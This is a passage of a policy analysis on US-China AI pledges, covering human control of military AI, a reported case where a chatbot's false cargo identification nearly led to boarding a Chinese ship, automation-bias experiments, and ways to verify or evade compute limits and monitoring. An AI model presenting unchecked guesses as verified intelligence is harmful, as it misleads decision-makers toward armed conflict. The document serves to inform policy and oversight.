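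"Involved" is a much weaker word than "control". An officer who switches on a system, or watches it work on a screen, is involved, but to have control the officer must at least be able to change what happens.

"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the kind of weapon, the expected deaths or the risk of a wider war. An autonomous drone that sank one Chinese patrol boat would be a tiny operation but could start a war. Between two nuclear powers, the risk of escalation is probably the measure that matters, but it is also the hardest to judge in advance. Bessent's third version also covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could personally order an air campaign and then let software choose the targets for a month.

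### AI that decides, recommends or informs

Armed forces can give AI three different jobs. It can decide, as when a drone finds a target and fires without human approval. It can recommend, as when software ranks possible targets and an officer approves them. Or it can inform, by supplying intelligence or warnings that people act on.

Both pledges clearly cover AI that makes decisions. They are unclear about AI that recommends actions, because an officer who approves every recommendation has formally made every decision. They barely cover AI that provides information, though a false warning can lead a president who is in full control to make the wrong choice.

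Two months before the Lima meeting, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, dozens of governments endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had since changed its position. He replied only that the two sides had lacked an agreement at Woodside and now had one. The Lima statement covers the decision itself but does not mention informing or executing it, so China may have accepted a narrower promise without changing its mind about the broader one. It could also have objected to other parts of the Seoul document.

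Human control requires a person who has information beyond the machine's conclusion, time to think, and the willingness to act on doubts. In the best-known case of a person overruling a false warning, a Soviet satellite system reported in September 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to think and reported a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. An officer who sees only the machine's conclusion has no basis for rejecting it, whatever the officer's rank.

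AI puts the most pressure on one condition for human control, which is time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, helped by software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. If ten teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The actual time was probably longer, because planners choose many targets before a war begins.

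More time does not guarantee a better decision. In late February an American missile struck an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The extent of AI's role is disputed. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and former military leaders said that the site in Minab was the sort of target planners select in advance, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving ones. If they are right, the strike would not have broken any promise to keep humans in control.

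### The Chinese ship

The hardest case for both pledges became public two months before the Shenzhen meeting. On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the US military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.

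The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* traces the underlying intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

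The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers learn to trust a standard report because they assume someone has weighed the evidence before writing it. Here the format made a chatbot's guess look like checked work, and the report had no label to show readers how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's sources described the plans to intercept the vessel, two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake. More experienced analysts caught it, according to The Indian Express.

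The public accounts do not explain what prompted this second look. The military may always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the system worked, though late, or one officer may have happened to have doubts, in which case the two countries were lucky. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon declined to discuss the case, but *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, in the Daily Beast, quotes its commitment to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The story therefore rests on anonymous sources, though there are several and they agree on the main points.

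One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war", which may be too strong. Navies sometimes board merchant ships without starting a war, and Beijing might have settled for a furious protest. But American forces were already fighting Iran, and armed Americans searching a Chinese ship for nuclear parts that did not exist would have caused a serious crisis even if nobody had fired a shot.

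Neither pledge would have prevented this. Lima concerns the use of nuclear weapons, which no one was considering. Shenzhen came months later, and it would not have helped even if it had been in force, because people were involved throughout. An analyst wrote the question and sent the report, commanders ordered the preparations, and crews flew the aircraft. The AI system supplied false information rather than making a military decision in the usual sense. People would also have argued about whether boarding one ship is a "major" operation.

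The incident channel would not have helped much either. Until the late check, no one in the chain of command seems to have known that an AI error had led to the operation, so they had nothing to report, and by the time they knew, the immediate danger was over. An ordinary question to Beijing about the cargo might have exposed the mistake, but a government that believes it has caught a rival shipping nuclear components is unlikely to ask before acting.

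One source told CNN that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. Some officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. Several recent experiments have measured it in settings that resemble parts of the ship case.

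Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), ran two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants usually changed their answers. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, roughly what guessing would achieve.

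This was a harsh test, because the images flashed past and participants had little to go on except an uncertain memory. They were also ordinary volunteers, and no real lives were at stake. Trained officers might do better. But intelligence staff also work under time pressure with incomplete information, and they have more reason than the volunteers to think their tools are good.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little about it relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This matters for the Pentagon's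 AI strategy of January 2026, which aims to give advanced tools to three million civilian and military staff, most of whom will know only a little about AI for some time.

Training may not be enough. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of the physicians received sound advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Physicians given sound advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored about 73%. The trial was small and tested physicians rather than military staff, but it is the closest of the three to the American analyst's case, because skilled professionals consulted a chatbot that was confidently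 wrong on some points and right on others.

These experiments suggest that human approvers miss some of a machine's errors, and miss more when they have no independent information. None shows that people approve everything a machine proposes. Some of Holbrook's participants held firm, and the officials who checked the ship report found the error. Under a pledge that requires only that a person be involved, that person would count as a safeguard with or without independent information.

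### What each country's own rules require

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten by the Biden administration in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who understands a weapon and decides where and when to release it may have exercised enough judgement.

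Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, because waiting for a person to act could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive governs weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Hegseth presented the January strategy as a way to remove bureaucratic barriers. He may be right that some are pointless, but in the ship case an extra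 review step stopped the operation.

American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States publicly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This is close to the wording China declined to endorse in Seoul, and it covers more than the pledge Washington later made to Beijing in Lima.

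Companies can set limits too, although governments may resist them. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier should have any say in military policy, so it doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted the weapons Anthropic had ruled out.

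As far as outsiders know, China's military has not published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, so they have to infer its position from papers submitted to the United Nations. In 2018 Beijing said that unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate with no human involvement at any point in the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost everything an armed force would want to buy would be allowed, including a drone that its operators can switch off.

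A Chinese paper of December 2021 was more demanding in tone, calling for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. The following year Beijing distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons, which it would prohibit, from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control. Beijing did not specify how much a person has to do for a weapon to count as controlled.

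The stated positions of the United States and China are closer than their arguments suggest. Both allow weapons that choose their own targets under some human supervision, and neither requires a person to approve every attack. The American rules are more useful to an outsider because they name the officials whose approval is required and describe the exceptions. Xi's phrase about human control follows China's usual language. Bessent's word "involved" is a weaker standard than the one in either country's documents.

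### What a vague pledge is worth

On the night of the Lima meeting, Sullivan argued for starting with something vague. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with strong AI industries being unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area. He thought the two countries had to begin with basic principles and build from there. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, singled out the nuclear pledge as the notable development and found that the rest of the White House account largely repeated the one from Woodside.

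A pledge can also help inside a government, because an officer who objects to taking people out of a decision can point to what the president agreed with Xi, which is easier than making the case from scratch. It can help negotiators too. Now that Bessent says the presidents have agreed on the principle, their officials have a reason to ask each other what it means.

The case against the pledges is that both countries can keep them without changing anything they plan to do. Sullivan conceded as much about the Lima pledge, since neither government intended to do what it forbids. Nothing in Bessent's description of the more ambitious-looking Shenzhen pledge would stop the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had announced seven weeks earlier, from using weapons that pick their own targets in small engagements. As he described it, the pledge would also allow the autonomous weapons that China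 classes as acceptable. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

The vagueness of the presidents' agreement could even make matters worse. Suppose an American drone, acting autonomously, destroys a Chinese one over the South China Sea. Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking the agreement, and Washington could answer that the action was not major. Each would believe it was right, and they would then be arguing about bad faith as well as the original clash. Neither could check what the other's software had done.

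These objections apply more to the Shenzhen understanding than to the Lima promise. The Lima promise is narrow, but both governments wrote it down in the same words, and everyone would recognise the use of nuclear weapons. It has not yet led to anything further, though the long break in talks under the new administration may explain that better than any fault in the text. The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed wording to build on. Liao told VOA that fatal AI mistakes would keep happening until a catastrophe forced everyone to reconsider, and that governments should do the homework first.

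The two governments could begin that work without a treaty on autonomous weapons, by defining "major" to include any planned use of force, however small, against the other's ships, aircraft or troops. They could then promise that analysts will mark any part of an intelligence report that AI produced, and that someone who did not write the report will compare it with the original sources before forces move. In the spring of 2026, such a rule would have required the check on the Chinese ship's cargo to happen before the aircraft took off. The rule would slow decisions somewhat, so both militaries would want an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, where they have only seconds to decide and the target is unlikely to have a crew.

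## What each side could verify

How much checking a promise needs depends mostly on what the honest side loses if the other cheats. If one government fails to alert the other about a stray AI agent, the other is roughly where it would have been without a channel. But a government that stops training large models while its rival secretly continues could fall far behind, and might find out too late to catch up. The table starts with the commitment that needs the least checking.

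| Commitment | What a violation would look like | What an outsider could observe | What an inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending alerts | A government knows of a reportable incident and keeps quiet, or sends a late or false account | Traces in its own networks; later leaks, lawsuits and company disclosures | When the company told its government, and what officials did next |
| Exchanging testing methods | A government hands over an outdated test, or results from a different model | Whether the test works on models the recipient already has | Which model the testers used, and any results they left out |
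| Keeping humans in control | A weapon or command system acts without the human involvement promised | Very little before fighting starts | The software and procedures on the day of the visit |
| Limiting or pausing training | A secret training run, or forbidden work in a declared data centre | Large buildings, cooling equipment, power use, chip sales | The number of chips and, with deeper access, what they are doing |

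### Alerts and tests

To prove that a government held back an alert, the other side would need to know when officials first heard of the incident. The Australian record of the Medicare breach includes this information, but only because the Australian government tabled its emails in parliament. Beijing could not demand such records from Washington. Some withheld alerts will therefore go undetected, and two governments that want a channel have to accept that.

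Each side can partly check the test methods it receives from the other. If American officials share a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, Chinese engineers can run it on their own models and see whether it separates strong ones from weak ones, but they cannot tell whether the Americans kept back a better test.

Results are harder to check than methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the testers must have the right model, neither side may steal secrets during the test, and the test must measure something useful. One proposed tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from both. Some Nvidia chips already include a version, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack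 by a determined state. They also consider the science of testing models immature, so even a genuine result from the right model may reveal little about how dangerous that model is.

Companies are wary even of inspectors they have invited. METR, an American evaluation group, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the existence of the redactions. But a reader in Beijing would have to trust an American evaluator's judgement of evidence that an American company had withheld. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less than METR did.

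### Why human control is so hard to check

A pledge on human control concerns how someone reached a decision, which leaves few physical traces. A drone that finds its own targets could have one mode in which it sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval, and another in which it fires without approval. The airframe, camera, radio and warhead are the same in both modes, and the difference may be a single software setting. An inspector could therefore count every drone in the country without learning which mode the military uses.

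A military could also show inspectors software that always requires human approval, then install a different version after they leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short string of characters that changes if the program does, and compare it with what they find on later visits. But they would need surprise access to the weapons, and confidence that each drone's computer was reporting the program it really runs. They would have no access during a war, when the temptation to remove the human is greatest. Even in peacetime, armed forces have a good reason to hide the code, because a rival who knows how a drone recognises a target can work out how to fool it.

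Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so most militaries will want drones that can finish a mission alone. The ability to fire without approval therefore doesn't prove bad faith. Banning that ability would be easier to check than banning its use, though still not easy. It would also go well beyond anything the two presidents have endorsed.

Conduct in battle offers some clues about whether a person approved each strike. If a drone picks out and hits a moving vehicle while jamming blocks every radio link, probably no one approved that particular shot, although a commander may have approved the type of target in advance. An operator who approves 40 strikes in a minute is not reviewing them. Governments could also keep tamper-resistant logs of each approval and produce them after a clash. A log would show that somebody pressed a button, but not whether that person had the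 time or information to refuse.

Research on verifying AI agreements offers little help here. Scher and Thiergart mention autonomous weapons only as a possible subject for other agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes military limits among the rules its methods might support, but those methods monitor thousands of chips working for months, and a drone may need only one chip.

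### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The United States and China have already tried an agreement that depended on officials' intent. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, they agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

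Both countries spy on foreign companies for national security purposes, and the phrase was meant to let them continue. Chinese hackers who copied an American aircraft maker's files to learn about a fighter's radar would break the agreement only if they passed the files to a Chinese manufacturer to help it compete. The victim can find out which files the hackers took, but rarely who read them afterwards.

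There is some evidence that theft fell. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a marked drop in successful break-ins by groups it linked to China. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited China's military reforms and American pressure, which included criminal charges against Chinese officers. Another American security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies. The first attempt it described came the day after the agreement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Beijing denied stealing trade secrets.

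All of these findings could be correct. Detected break-ins fall if hackers stop, but also if more skilful hackers replace clumsy ones, and some analysts thought China was moving the work from its army to its more careful civilian intelligence service. Security companies also see mainly their own customers' networks. Theft probably fell for a while, and the threat of American sanctions may have contributed more to that than the text of the 2015 agreement. A pledge on human control would be even harder to judge, because there would be no equivalent of break-ins to count.

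### How big a training run is

Limits on training are easier to check in one respect, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects. Most proposals limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a specific ban, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define frontier models.

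To calculate the number of chips, suppose each one performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a standard unit.

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 / 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could use those chip-days by running about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. The other figures in this table are calculated from that rate.

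| Operations in the run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for one year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | 79,000 | 79 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 | 7.9 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | 79 | 0.08 MW |

A developer therefore needs a large industrial site to finish a run of 10^26 operations quickly, but a much smaller one if the run can take a year. Newer chips do more work per unit of power, which shrinks the site further.

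### Finding the computers

Verification would start with each government declaring its AI data centres and the chips inside them. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of the owners and locations of AI chips as highly feasible within a year. Each government could rely on the registry only to the extent that it could detect what the other had left out.

Satellite images work well for detecting large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four below that size. They caution that their 10 MW figure rests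 on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same power day and night, as a busy data centre does. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power this way, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured the method's false alarm rate. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to get the records.

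All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 of these chips and about 29 days on 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another hiding place and notes that nobody had seriously studied whether outsiders could detect a cluster there.

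Checking chip records looks more promising than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore follow most new chips from the production line to a data centre.

The main difficulty is accounting for chips already in use. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. If those were all H100s, they could carry out about 35 runs of 10^26 operations at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.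 An honest declaration would be awkward for China because it would have to include chips smuggled into the country in breach of American export controls.

### Checking what the computers do

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they allowed access. These checks would show that the chips are where they should be, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

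Several methods aim to check whether a data centre did the work its operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. The method does not cover undeclared data centres. Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust, although that requires access to code and models that each government may guard like military secrets.

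Measuring power use and network activity is less intrusive. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart suspect a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20% more slowly. They prefer to restrict the wiring, with inspectors dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips that have fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer text questions, but could not easily combine to train a large model, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the slow connections would also hamper permitted services that handle images or video.

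The most precise method would be a meter inside each chip that counts operations. Ansari says it still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then another four years before enough chips have it. Of the 20 hardware methods he reviewed, the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of checking, three technical and three that rely on people, and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The methods available now mostly replace technology with access, which two distrustful governments are least willing to give.

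### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues describe only one of the six layers, whistleblower programmes, as ready to implement. Two other layers, staff interviews and ordinary spying, also depend on people. Whether any of the three works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

In a simple model, a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Having fewer employees also lowers it, so informants, like satellites, are less useful for detecting small projects.

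The figures are invented, and 1% is probably generous for a state project. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a hidden data centre could face espionage charges, and so could an American who revealed a classified one to China. Protecting informants would require changes to both countries' secrecy laws and probably a way for informants' families to leave, since few people would trust a promise of protection from the government they had just exposed.

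### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed a figure that makes verification harder. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably less, and the count includes later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

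A training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would have missed most of the year's models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

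The lower threshold makes sense for domestic law, where a regulator knows who the developers are, but the table above shows why it would be hard to verify in a treaty. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days and draws 2.9 MW, well below the size that satellite images reliably reveal. A limit low enough to catch capable models would therefore forbid runs that satellites can't reliably detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, sets its ban at 10^24 operations. It relies on tracking chips and acknowledges that better training methods would weaken it.

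Computing limits can still be useful despite Kaplan's figure. He wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. A secret project would need Anthropic's methods as well as the same number of chips, although methods spread.

Measures of what a model can do would track the danger more closely. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing that number. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of ability. Kaplan would combine ability tests with other checks, including outside auditors based inside the companies. Satellites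 can't measure any of these, so a treaty that used them would depend almost entirely on access to laboratories.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, a claim that is hard to verify from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. It nevertheless accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. American securities law offers some check on such claims, but little assurance to a government in Beijing. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

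### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for combining these methods is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group's scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, from 2030 to 2040.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the steps. The United States and China publicly declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models, while inspectors check that chips are only running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes. Kimmel gives 2029 as the date by which the pause would start. The plan also requires developers to share advances in training methods publicly, which the planners thought would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use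 them.

Kokotajlo's group rejected a permanent pause because they expected it to collapse within years or decades, and because the chance of someone succeeding in secret would grow the longer it lasted. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers" but thought the benefits of AI depended on avoiding its risks.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens this plan more than most. If fewer chips suffice for a dangerous model, more secret projects become possible, and public training methods would help all of them. Another commenter on backslashN's post concluded that the pause could not last as long as the planners had assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against one version of this worry. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and the planners estimate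 that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10% of the world's supply. These figures are reassuring about phones, but less so about several hidden data centres with 5,000 AI chips each, the case that worries Scher and Thiergart.

Kimmel's objections are political. Beijing may see such a deal as a disguised attempt to contain it. It also appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel considers this the better guide to how it will act on AI. Kimmel also asked two groups of experts to rate 12 topics for official talks. Those who had taken part in government dialogues with China gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Experts from unofficial AI safety talks were more optimistic about almost every topic,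 perhaps because they have spent less time negotiating with the Chinese government.

Others question whether the United States needs a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Slower American releases would give them less to copy, so the United States might be able to regulate alone without losing its lead. If so, it would not need much of the verification that a deal would require. But regulating alone would slow China only indirectly, and would give the United States no say over how carefully Chinese laboratories work.

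A pause can also go wrong even if both governments sign. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could use up the political will for a better one while chips pile up, making later progress faster and more dangerous. It still says a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

The two governments could try the plan's first step without committing to the rest. Each could declare its data centres above 10 MW, which satellite images largely reveal anyway, and check the other's list against its own intelligence. If one side's list left out a site the other already knew about, the other would have an early warning against going further, having risked fairly little.

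## Why the two governments distrust the talks

Influential people in both capitals believe, for different reasons, that the other government wants the talks mainly to gain an advantage. Neither government would hand over even a list of its large data centres if it believed this.

### What Beijing suspects

The Chinese government worries that the United States, which leads in AI, has begun to recommend caution just as China catches up. Sullivan, an outsider, said that Beijing regards American proposals for limits as a trap, and Chinese statements support his description. On 12 September 2026, eight days before the New York session, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which he said would require China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and the equipment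 to make them. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei does not speak for the US government, and two days later Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". But the essay combined a slowdown for everyone with measures to keep China behind, so a Chinese reader could easily see the slowdown as cover for those measures. Some American supporters of talks have written in a similar way. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, as wanting agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American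 capabilities. An official in Beijing would notice that McGuire called only the American constraints modest.

Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. A July commentary in the Global Times, which Asia Times summarised, argued that Washington no longer expects to defeat China with a single move and is trying to prolong its lead instead. Anyone who believes this will suspect that a proposal to slow down is also meant to prolong that lead.

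Chinese scholars are more open to talks but insist on equal terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarised in May, supports exchanges on incident reports and methods for testing models. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines, and warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow cooperation, including a way to communicate about incidents. Both wrote around the time of the Beijing summit, when the official mood was favourable, so they probably represent the friendlier end of Chinese opinion. Even so, their proposals resemble the incident channel the two governments later agreed on.

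### What Washington suspects

Some Americans suspect that Beijing wants the talks to drag on. Kimmel describes a vocal group of policymakers who think China gives up very little in direct negotiations and benefits from delay, because nothing changes in the meantime.

Others expect Beijing to use the talks to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and gets easier terms. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations under President Obama, which Washington now believes left American companies worse off. The Geneva meeting seemed to fit the pattern. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Chinese delegates came to seek relief from export controls.

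Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a more innocent explanation for why China's Foreign Ministry led the delegation, with the technology agencies in support. Beijing seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with Washington, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate change. If so, it did not send diplomats as a tactic, but the American delegation had no easy way to know that.

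A third group fears the theft of intellectual property. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve such theft. But Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan for talks, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details.

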